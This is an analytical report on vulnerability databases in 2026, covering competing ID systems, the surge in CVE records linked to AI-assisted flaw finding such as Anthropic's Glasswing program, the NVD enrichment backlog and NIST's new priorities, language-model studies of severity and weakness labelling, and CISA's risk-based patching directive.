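GCVE is also developing a use for its numbers that should cause little confusion. In July it set aside issuer number 65530 for corrections and additions to existing CVE records, though the format is still a draft. The added record is meant to keep the original's number, so an addition to React2Shell would still end in 2025-55182. Somebody could then add Next.js to the list of affected products without waiting for Meta or NIST. The original record would stay as it was, and readers could see who made the addition.

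A flaw with only an independent GCVE number could not enter the KEV catalog or get an EPSS estimate, because both cover only flaws with CVE IDs. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of medical devices includes requirements to monitor the KEV catalog and the NVD. A manufacturer could monitor both and still miss the flaw.

### China's two databases

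China has run two separate national databases for much longer than Europe has had its own. China's national response team runs CNVD, and an evaluation center linked to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence agency, runs CNNVD. Both list CVE IDs beside their own numbers, so CVE has remained the common numbering system even though several national ones have existed for years.

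The best-known studies of how quickly these databases add flaws are old. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that China's CNNVD added flaws an average of 13 days after their first public disclosure, compared with 33 days for the American NVD. Someone who used both would often have learned of a flaw sooner than someone who used only the NVD.

A second Recorded Future study that year found that CNNVD was unusually slow to publish some of the most serious flaws. The company suspected the ministry was holding them back while it considered using them in its own operations. In 2018, Recorded Future reported that CNNVD had changed the publication dates of nearly all the delayed entries, which hid the delays. These findings predate China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws to the state and do not show how fast either database is now.

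They do show why a common identifier matters. Recorded Future compared the two countries' dates by matching entries by CVE ID. If CNNVD had used only its own numbers, outsiders would have struggled much more to notice that particular flaws were missing. A second database can expose delays or omissions in the first, but only if people can match entries between the two.

### GitHub and OSV

In a more recent example, the open-source databases GitHub's advisories and OSV have their own numbers but list CVE IDs as alternative names for the same flaws.

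*Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) tested whether other databases could supply links to the code changes that fixed flaws. NVD records often lack these links. In the samples the researchers checked, at least one link was correct for 352 of 373 NVD records with links from GitHub (94.4%) and 220 of 248 with links from OSV (88.7%). These percentages measure the links' accuracy, not coverage of the NVD. GitHub supplied candidate links for 12,675 NVD records and OSV for only 697.

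Syed (2026), in *Never Emitted*, checked the match in the other direction by looking up the CVE IDs of 309 GitHub advisories in the CVE Program's own service. All 309 advisories credited someone for the discovery. The service had records for 303 of the IDs but none for the other six, although GitHub had published advisories that used them. The files for those six advisories, and for a seventh, were also missing from the bulk collection that many other databases copy.

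A match rate of 98% is good for two systems run by different organizations, but Syed selected only advisories that already had a CVE ID, which favors a high rate. The study therefore cannot measure how many GitHub advisories have no counterpart in CVE.

Syed's main finding is that matching records can still lose information. GitHub had issued the CVE IDs for 238 of the advisories and credited the finders on its website, but none of those CVE records named them. Another 43 CVE records in the sample, from other CNAs, did include credits, but the NVD's copies omit them all because its format has no field for them. Defenders can manage without the credits, but public credit is often the only reward a finder gets.

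More important disagreements also occur under a single CVE ID. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that the NVD and CNAs give different severity scores to the same flaws. Mandl and Mandl explain that scanners also disagree, partly because they use different sources and collect data at different times. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) calls the databases fragmented, even though it describes CVE IDs as their common reference.

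### Which problems a shared identifier would solve

Critics sometimes blame new databases for problems that would exist anyway. Even if every database used CVE IDs, NIST and Microsoft could give the same flaw different scores, and one database could publish a correction before another.

| Problem | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting severity scores | Several organizations assess the same flaw | Showing who gave each score and why |
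| Different dates and details | Databases update at different times | Showing the source and time of each change |
| Duplicate alerts and scattered evidence of attacks | No shared identifier for the flaw | A CVE ID or an accurate link in every entry |
| Alerts for the wrong software, or none at all | No shared product name | A common catalogue of product names |
| New records stop everywhere | Everyone depends on one service | A second organization that can publish |

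Disagreement over scores can be useful because it shows defenders that a judgment is uncertain, but giving one flaw two unlinked ID numbers has no such benefit. Haiman Wong, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Europe’s GCVE Raises Concerns Over Fragmentation in Vulnerability Databases*, thinks a second system could provide resilience and corroboration but would quickly lose value if the systems began to identify, label or prioritize flaws differently.

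On this evidence, the critics are right to defend the common identifier, but not every additional database threatens it. The EUVD, GitHub and the Chinese databases have all added their own numbers and still cite CVE IDs. GCVE poses a greater risk because it allows independent numbers and only encourages issuers to link them. It could reduce that risk by requiring issuers to cite the CVE ID if one exists, or add it if the CVE Program assigns one later.

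That rule would also make GCVE more useful in an emergency. If the CVE Program stopped, issuers could publish under GCVE numbers and add CVE IDs once it resumed. Someone would then have to find the flaws that several issuers had numbered separately, but nobody at GCVE has the authority to decide which records to merge.

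## How much AI is adding to the number of reported flaws

By mid-November 2026, the CVE Program had published more records for the year than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Whoever runs the program, or a substitute for it, has to handle that volume. AI is the most obvious possible cause of the increase, but CNAs rarely record how someone found a flaw, so researchers have to estimate AI's contribution indirectly.

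### Yearly counts

The figures below for 2020 to 2022 come from ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* (2026). Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) reports 48,175 records for 2025, after growth of 38% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, which implies about 29,000 in 2023. For 2026, *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a count of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on the afternoon of 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning.

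| Year | CVE records published | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,941 | +2% |
| 2021 | 21,469 | +13% |
| 2022 | 25,814 | +20% |
| 2023 | about 29,000 | +12% |
| 2024 | about 40,000 | +38% |
| 2025 | about 48,200 | +21% |
| 2026, to mid-November | 98,000 to 100,000 | Already more than double |

Counts of CVE records for the same year rarely match exactly. For 2025, CVE.ICU gives 48,150, Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185, and *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) gives more than 49,100. CNAs reject some records after publishing them, and a count that includes rejected records will be higher. CNAs and others also amend records, which changes past monthly figures, as Epoch AI (2026) found with its own data.

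VulnCheck's report of 9 November gives 93,450 records for the year, almost 6,800 fewer than its count four days later. Adding that many records in four days would be more than three times the usual pace, so the two figures probably come from different data or cutoff dates.

### Forecasts for 2026

On 11 February, FIRST, the association of incident response teams, published a central estimate of 59,427 records for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that FIRST also considered 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". In June, FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the count passed that figure in September.

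FIRST's February forecast was more accurate than some accounts suggest. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that publications through April ran 46.3% above it. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives the same percentage and takes the February forecast to be 43,757, well below FIRST's published median. Spreading the published median over the year in the same proportions as that lower figure gives about 18,800 records for January to April. The actual number was 20,293, about 8% higher.

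The bigger error came later, because the pace kept rising. CNAs published about 170 records a day from January to April, about 340 a day from May to mid-September, and about 510 a day over the following two months. The year's total passed 67,000 in mid-September. A projection that month of about 96,000 for the full year roughly matched the average pace up to then, but the total passed it by mid-November.

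If the autumn pace has continued, the total reached about 108,000 on 5 December and will end the year near 120,000, slightly above the top of FIRST's February range. *2026年12月4日の脆弱性* (2026), from the Japanese tracker 脆弱性ウォッチ, listed 529 flaws on 4 December. That is consistent with the autumn pace, but one site's list for one day is weak evidence. One of those flaws is numbered CVE-2026-139934, but CNAs reserve IDs in advance, so the highest number in use overstates how many records exist.

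### A natural experiment at thirteen companies

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model needs little human help to read a program's code, find flaws in it and write working attacks. The twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, could use it to defend their own software and open-source projects. Some had been using it since March. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations.

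In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) uses the launch to measure the effect of access to such a model. Flaw counts were rising everywhere, so besides the partners' counts before and after April, Mosk needed those of similar companies that could not get the model. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models, so Mosk compares the thirteen Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones from October 2025 to September 2026. Adding Russian companies makes little difference because nine of them contributed only ten flaws.

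The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a company with access published 20 flaws a month before the launch and 60 a month afterwards, while a company without access went from 10 to 15, a rise of half. If the first company would also have grown by half without the model, it would have reached 30. Its actual count was twice that, so access doubled the number of flaws it published.

Mosk compares percentage growth because a Glasswing company typically publishes far more flaws than a Chinese one. He uses logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. In the example, log 3 minus log 1.5 is log 2, or about 0.69. Mosk's actual estimate is 0.78, which means companies with access published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they otherwise would have. Starting from an average of 29 a month, that is about 36 more for each company, or 470 for all thirteen.

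This result depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before the companies got access, and no effect when treating the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. The effect remains large when any one company is left out. China's strict disclosure rules could have distorted the comparison if they had tightened in 2026, but Mosk found no sign of that.

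In a second comparison, with 26 large companies outside China, the Glasswing companies published only about 40% more, and this estimate is less certain. The 26 companies are in some ways a better match than the Chinese ones, because they could use the same public AI models and did not have to follow Chinese disclosure rules. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received Mythos in June. The shorter period explains part of the gap between the two estimates, since the effect in the comparison with Chinese companies was also smaller in the first two months. "More than doubled" is the best estimate against companies with no access at all, but Mythos's advantage over other good tools may be smaller.

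### What the companies found

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their expected level. AI finds memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms them, but disclosures of flaws that can be found only by understanding what a program should do, such as a missing permission check, also about doubled.

The companies do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE ID and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. Known finds by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32.

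These internal finds account for only a third of the increase, or two fifths if they include flaws whose advisories credit nobody. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. Those people did not have Mythos, but they may have used public AI tools, or the publicity may have drawn them to these companies' products. Either way, Mosk's estimate includes more than the flaws Mythos found directly.

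### Fixes and outside researchers

If flaws were being found faster than the companies could fix them, fixes should have taken longer. Mosk checked this with flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when it does so. Relative to other makers, Glasswing companies fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median delay at Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, was still one day.

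These figures leave out flaws that a company has found but neither fixed nor disclosed, so the number of such flaws could grow without affecting either measure. Mosk also cannot see whether customers installed the fixes.

Outside researchers, who often earn rewards called bug bounties for reporting flaws, changed where they looked. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. The Glasswing specialists were no more likely than the others to stop reporting flaws altogether. The drop in reports on Glasswing code is small in absolute terms, about one flaw every two years per specialist, and part of it may continue an earlier decline.

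### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws by a month after publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese companies, mainly because fewer of the new flaws were already under attack when they became public.

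The number of exploited flaws did not change, however. Their share fell because the total grew, roughly as if attackers had used 6 flaws out of 400 in one month and 6 out of 800 in a later one. Attackers were not using the additional flaws. Fixing them may have prevented later attacks, but Mosk could not show that it did.

Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The finding rests on very few cases. In the main study period, attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing companies. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

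### The market as a whole

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looks beyond the Glasswing companies and concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited, and which types people find. The table uses Google's figures as reported in Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), except for the number of disclosures in January, which is Gamblin's count. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the product's maker has disclosed it.

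| Flaws per month | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 4,283 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | +151% |
| High-risk | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) | +167% |
| Exploited | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (January to August 2026 average) | +71% |
| Zero-days | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (January to August 2026 average) | +38% |

High-risk flaws kept pace with the total and still make up about 3% of it. Google also reports fewer low-risk flaws, and more flaws that pose a moderate risk or let an attacker run code remotely. It attributes the high-risk flaws to a wider range of affected companies and the way software makers bunch their announcements, not specifically to AI.

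By contrast, Trend Micro reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. The two claims use different ratings, and much of the fall in the critical share came before Mythos. Critical flaws made up 13% of the 2020 records, according to ProjectDiscovery's figures, and 8% of the 2025 records, according to Mondoo's.

Other lists also show more exploitation, though the size of the increase differs. CISA added 324 flaws to its KEV catalog in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's broader catalog lists 1,363 for 2026, but the company says the exploited share of all flaws has stayed at about 1.4%, so by that measure exploitation has grown as fast as disclosure.

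Gamblin argues that "volume is not burden", because less than 1% of the new records expected from GitHub and VulnCheck in the rest of 2026 would be in the KEV catalog or have an EPSS score above 10%. That is a good reason not to treat every record as an emergency, but someone still has to work out which records matter, and that is harder now that NIST enriches only some records.

### Flaws found and flaws published

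CVE counts appear to leave out most of what AI has found so far. Anthropic reported in May that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month of the launch, and most were still undisclosed. Mosk estimates that the thirteen companies are making 470 additional disclosures a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months, though the comparison is rough because other organizations also had early access.

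Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals. The table combines figures from Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) with a count of CVE records from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source findings, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
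| Findings that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Findings for which projects had released a fix | 629 |
| CVE records that credit Anthropic | 442 |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, sees these totals as a failure and counts only 217 fixes. That figure covers entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's public list, while Cornelißen's 629 also includes fixes that projects released without answering Anthropic's report. Even 629 is less than 2% of the findings, though some of the rest will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic says human checking limits its pace and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

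The list excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products. These can be numerous. Mozilla, for example, fixed 22 flaws found by Anthropic's models in version 148 of its Firefox browser, and 271 found by a newer model in version 150, Gamblin reports. Yet Mozilla published only 176 CVE records from January to April, up from 73 a year earlier. A company can fix a flaw without giving it its own record, so patch counts and CVE counts can change at very different rates.

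Disclosure policy will also affect the counts. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Researchers commonly allow 90 days. A shorter wait would make records appear sooner and temporarily raise the count, even if nobody found more flaws.

### Separating the causes

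The number of CVE records grew in early 2026 mainly because reporting changed. GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. This increase accounted for more than half of the program's growth. Gamblin attributes it to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE IDs to older advisories that had only GitHub's own numbers. VulnCheck, which assigns IDs to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 records to 837. Many of these flaws were already public, so the number of records grew faster than the number of newly discovered flaws.

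The growing number of CNAs explains less of the increase. Their number rose by about 17% between April 2025 and August 2026, while the number of records more than doubled. New CNAs also take over work that others used to do. MITRE published 29% fewer records in early 2026, as more software makers assigned their own IDs.

More software means more flaws, but the amount of software in the world did not double in a few months. AI-written programs may also add less to CVE counts than to the actual number of flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarizes a report predicting that many flaws in short-lived, made-to-order applications will never be recorded in a registry.

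These causes seem too small to explain the summer's numbers. In May, Gamblin projected about 5,500 records for August if publishing patterns held, but Google counted 10,740. AI-assisted searching is the most likely source of most of the difference. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks it drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The case for AI rests partly on ruling out other causes, so it would be weaker if GitHub's campaign had sped up after April.

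Little of the growth comes directly from Glasswing. Mosk's totals allow a rough split.

| Average CVE records per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing companies' products | about 340 | about 1,700 |
| All other products | about 3,500 | about 8,800 |

About four fifths of the increase was in products from companies outside the original thirteen. Some of those companies gained access in June, but most of those who found the flaws probably used other tools. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) reports that the rise at large software makers had also begun by February, before the announcement. Epoch AI adds that some of the growth may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, which is hard to separate from better tools because news about the tools creates the interest.

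Credits in the records cannot show how many reported flaws were found with AI. VulnCheck's 442 records that credit Anthropic are only about 0.5% of the year's total, but when a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw, the record usually credits a person. Mosk found only 14 AI systems among 41,299 credited finders and could not identify a finder for 27% of the records. The CVE format already lets a CNA credit a tool as well as a person. If CNAs asked finders whether they had used AI and recorded the answer in the credits, next year's estimates would need much less guesswork.

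## Whether the National Vulnerability Database can keep up

More than 530 CNAs write CVE records, but one team of contractors at NIST adds the severity scores, weakness types and product names. That team fell behind in early 2024, two years before AI sharply increased the number of records. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add these details to every record.

NIST counted about 300,000 users of the NVD in the 30 days to 7 April 2026, according to *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The report is by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of.

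### How the backlog began

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept pace with new records. In February of that year their contract lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had two years' notice that the contract would end, and CISA did not renew its funding for the work, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*.

NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. To finish in four months, the analysts had to process about 3,250 old records a month as well as all the new ones, a total the inspector general puts at 6,200 a month. They have never processed more than 5,000 a month. NIST had no fully trained team until November 2024, and it also gave the analysts other work, such as answering emails. The inspector general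 estimates that even if all the analysts had been trained and had worked only on enrichment, they could have processed about 5,300 records a month, too few to meet the deadline.

NIST could have used CISA's help sooner. CISA began publishing its own enrichment data in May 2024, but the NVD's software could not show which agency had supplied which detail. NIST did not want to present CISA's work as its own, so it waited until March 2025 to use the data. Attribution matters, but ten months was a long delay in using data that was already public.

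The database's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). Even so, the backlog had passed 27,000 by the end of the year.

NIST also says it has always put exploited flaws first. The inspector general checked 226 flaws that CISA had added to its KEV catalog between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not yet analyzed. NIST took more than one weekday to enrich about 77 of them (34%). The inspector general set the one-day standard itself because NIST had not told its analysts how fast to work.

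NIST blames the growth in submissions, which it says "increased 263% between 2020 and 2025". That figure is probably a mistake, because published records rose by roughly 155%, from about 18,900 to 48,200. NIST may have meant that the 2025 total was 263% of the 2020 total, which is close to the published counts. The growth is large either way, but the lapsed contract, not the growth, explains why the backlog appeared so suddenly in February 2024.

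### The rules of 15 April 2026

Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

For flaws in the KEV catalog, NIST aims to finish within one business day, according to Strobes' *NIST NVD CVE Prioritization Update 2026*. All other new records still appear in the NVD but are marked "Not Scheduled".

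NIST gave a single status to every unenriched record that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026, which removed them from the queue for analysis. It may return to some of them if it has time. In February, Akhoundali and colleagues counted 28,394 records awaiting analysis and 975 under review, so the official backlog shrank by roughly 29,000 records that nobody had enriched. They also counted 94,568 "deferred" records, but these don't belong in the backlog because NIST has since relabeled them "Modified After Enrichment", meaning that its analysts had processed them once and somebody had changed them later.

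NIST used to give every flaw its own severity score, but it no longer routinely does so when the CNA has supplied one. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said analysts would still step in when a CNA's score does not seem to fit the flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reports. NIST had been trying a similar approach since June 2025 without making it official policy, while still checking the outside scores.

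The last rule concerns records that change after enrichment. NIST used to reanalyze all of them, but now reanalyzes one only if it knows of a change that materially affects its own data.

Anyone can email NIST to ask for enrichment, a separate score or a new analysis. This helps a researcher who already knows a flaw is dangerous, but it does much less for a company that has never heard of the flaw, because the record lacks the product name that would have alerted it.

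### The arithmetic of the queue

A simple formula shows why NIST gave up on enriching everything:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − completions, never below zero

The table applies it to 2025 and to two scenarios for 2026. The first uses September's projection of 96,000 new records, and the second uses the roughly 120,000 that the autumn pace implies. Both assume that NIST still tries to enrich every record and works at its 2025 speed.

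| Year | Backlog at start | Arrivals | Completions | Backlog at end | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 21,000 | 48,200 | 42,000 | about 27,000 | 4,000 a month |
| 2026, 96,000 arrivals | 27,000 | 96,000 | 42,000 | 81,000 | 8,000 a month |
| 2026, 120,000 arrivals | 27,000 | 120,000 | 42,000 | 105,000 | 10,000 a month |

The starting figure for 2025 is worked backward from the other numbers in its row.

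If 96,000 records arrived in a year, the backlog would triple. NIST would have to work 2.3 times as fast as in 2025 to stop it from growing, and almost three times as fast to clear it that year. Better management of the existing team would not be enough. Even at the 5,300 records a month that the inspector general thought possible with full staffing, the backlog would more than double, to about 59,000.

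The formula treats all records as equally important and equally laborious, but they differ in both respects. Under the April rules, NIST only has to keep up with the priority groups. At its 2025 speed, it could do that if those groups made up no more than 44% of 96,000 records, or 35% of 120,000. Their share of records depends largely on how broadly NIST interprets "software used within the federal government", since the government uses most of the best-known commercial products.

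The time each record takes is also changing. Dropping the second severity score saves work, but Booth said his team has to deal with a growing number of product names, largely because of discovery tools based on language models. A flaw in a product missing from NIST's dictionary takes longer because someone has to create the name first. Records that come back for a second analysis also add work, and the formula does not count them.

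### What defenders lose

Suppose a hospital uses a small company's scheduling program that no federal agency uses. A researcher finds a serious flaw in it, and the CNA publishes a record with a score of 9.1 but no machine-readable product name. The flaw belongs to none of NIST's priority groups, so NIST doesn't add the name, and a scanner that matches software by the NVD's product names raises no alert. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA notices, CISA adds it to the KEV catalog and NIST adds the product name within a day or so, which means the warning for software like this may come only after the first attacks.

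Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* calls the change bad news for organizations that depend mainly on the NVD and for scanners that rely on its product names. Tenable sells scanners, so it gains if customers look for an alternative, but the problem it describes follows from how such scanners work. An expert quoted by Security Magazine also expects a significant effect on tools built to rely on NVD data.

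For widely used products, the evidence so far suggests that product data arrives late rather than never. Mosk downloaded the NVD twice while studying the companies in Anthropic's Glasswing program. On 10 September 2026, 71% of the flaws published in their products since early June had product data. By 28 October, the share was 93%. NIST got to most of these records, but it took weeks, whereas React2Shell had waited 50 hours. The federal government uses many of these companies' products, so their flaws should be among the first that NIST handles. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how NIST would handle flaws in the hospital's scheduling program.

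Severity scores now depend more on who issued the record. To see how much judgment goes into a score, the inspector general had several of its own evaluators score the same flaws independently. Their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and that a second person checks every score. The test therefore shows how hard scoring is for newcomers but doesn't measure NIST's error rate.

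The inspector general concluded that NIST's own scores may no longer be necessary, since most CNAs supply scores and CISA fills gaps. NIST could save about $800,000 over two years by calculating fewer of them. But the same test also supports keeping them. If a score depends so much on the scorer, there is some value in having one organization score everything, especially when the alternative is a software maker scoring a flaw in its own product. Still, the maker may know things about the flaw that NIST doesn't, and CVSS is a weak guide to urgency whoever calculates it. Losing NIST's score probably matters much less than losing the product name.

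### Predicting scores from a description

NIST hopes that automation will close the gap. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on parts of the job.

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) took Phi-3.5-mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and trained it further on records from 2022 and 2023. They then tested it on 36,325 records from 2024. The model's only input was the written description of each flaw. Splitting the data by year matters because CVE descriptions are repetitive, and a random split could have put near-copies of the test records in the training data.

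For comparison, they tested a much simpler statistical method based on which words appear in the description. They also tried the language model without the extra training, on a sample of 2,000 records. The table shows how often each method agreed with the NVD.

| Method | Severity level | Weakness type | All eight CVSS judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |
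| Word-based method | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model without extra training | 20.8% | 25.7% | 2.4% |

The trained model is fast enough. It scored the whole 2024 set in under five hours, so 96,000 records would take about 13 hours. But it beat the word-based method by only a few points, which suggests that the descriptions often lack the necessary facts. For example, NIST gave CVE-2024-0008 a score of 8.8 because an attack needs some action by a user. The description does not mention a user, and the model gave it 9.8. Accuracy on severity fell to 61.7% on the shortest quarter of descriptions.

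The model also overstates severity. It rated 7,568 flaws critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its critical ratings were correct. It correctly rated only 11.4% of the flaws that NIST considered low in severity. These errors would add false alarms for defenders who already have too many urgent alerts. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted score of 9.8 before prioritizing the flaw.

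### Checking the human labels

A model trained on NIST's past work can at best imitate it, including its mistakes. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, measured how common those mistakes are. Their system, CWEAgent, never trains on NVD labels. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the description, the security advisory, the fix and the faulty code.
2. It summarizes them in eight fields, such as the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw and the security property that the flaw breaks.
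3. It compares the result with summaries, in the same format, of the 842 weakness types that MITRE allows for this purpose, and picks the best match. If the choice is close, it looks for more evidence.
4. A different AI model compares the choice with the NVD's label and judges whether the NVD's label is exact, defensible or contradicted by the evidence.

On 100 test cases, CWEAgent chose the correct type 85% of the time. Each case took about a minute and cost about seven cents. The researchers used only cases where two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right, so ordinary records are likely to be harder.

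They then ran it on 15,556 flaws in open-source software.

| Result | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| CWEAgent and the NVD agree exactly | 49.7% |
| The NVD's label differs but is defensible | 31.4% |
| CWEAgent is wrong and the NVD is right | 15.3% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 3.6% |

The last row contains 564 flaws. Two of the researchers read the evidence for each one and confirmed 434 errors. They reported these to the NVD, which acknowledged them.

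The most common error was to label a consequence of the flaw instead of its cause. In another error, a flaw in the text editor Vim let the program read past the end of a block of memory, but the NVD lists it as writing past the end. NIST's analysts sometimes made a record worse. CVE-2024-25618 let an outside login attach to an existing account with the same email address. The CNA correctly called this improper authentication, but NIST added a label meaning that authentication was missing.

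The April policy can also leave mistakes uncorrected. CVE-2026-28211 lets a malicious log file run Python code, but its label is for an attack on database queries. The record is not scheduled for enrichment, so no NIST analyst has reviewed the label.

CWEAgent looks useful for drafting labels and flagging suspicious ones, with an analyst making the decision. Nong and colleagues recommend a similar role for it. The results do not show that it labels better than people do. The second AI model marked CWEAgent's labels as wrong in 2,380 cases, more than five times the number of confirmed NVD errors. CWEAgent also had access to public code and fixes, which do not exist for most commercial software.

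They also simulated CWEAgent's effect on the backlog, using the queue formula for weakness labels alone. A person needed about four minutes per label. One copy of CWEAgent, running for the same 160 hours a month, would clear 27,000 records within a few months. But the simulation assumes 3,500 new records a month, the rate at which NIST enriched records in 2025. CNAs published about 4,000 a month that year. At 8,000 a month, the single copy would need about 20 months to clear the backlog. This is easy to fix because software can run all day, and a year's 96,000 labels would cost under $7,000, though paying people to check them would cost far more.

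Neither study tried to predict product names, which is a bigger limitation. The inspector general estimates that severity scores and product data take up about 80% of enrichment time. Weakness labels are part of the other 20%. If software did all the work in that 20% perfectly, the same staff could enrich at most 25% more records, or about 52,500 a year. To handle 96,000, they would have to cut the average time per record by 56%. The new rule on severity scores provides some of that saving, but most of the rest would have to come from product names, which analysts still assign largely by hand.

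### CISA's own enrichment

CISA's Vulnrichment program adds severity scores and weakness types directly to CVE records. Akhoundali and colleagues explain that it also records three things that help with deciding what to fix: whether there is a public method of attack or evidence of real attacks, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attack would give partial or total control.

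The inspector general found that CISA and NIST do nearly all the same enrichment tasks and estimated that the duplication had wasted about $200,000 since May 2024. Help Net Security reports that the two agencies also used the same contractor. A second source of data could protect defenders if one agency's program stopped, as NIST's did in 2024, but this backup is weaker because the agencies shared a contractor and belong to the same government.

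The substitutes work fairly well for scores and weakness types. When the NVD had no weakness type for a flaw, Mosk used the one from the CNA or CISA, which left only 5.8% of the roughly 161,000 flaws published between January 2024 and September 2026 without a type.

### Patching by risk

CISA has also changed its rules for federal civilian agencies, which use the data. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to put off the others (CISA, 2026). It replaces two older directives, including the one that set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog.

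Deadlines now depend on four factors, according to Tech Jacks Solutions:

- whether attackers can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives

For the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to patch and must also check for signs that an intruder has already got in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They have 14 or 60 days to patch other flaws, and can leave the least risky until the system's next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Agencies have 180 days to comply, ExecutiveGov reports, or until 7 December 2026.

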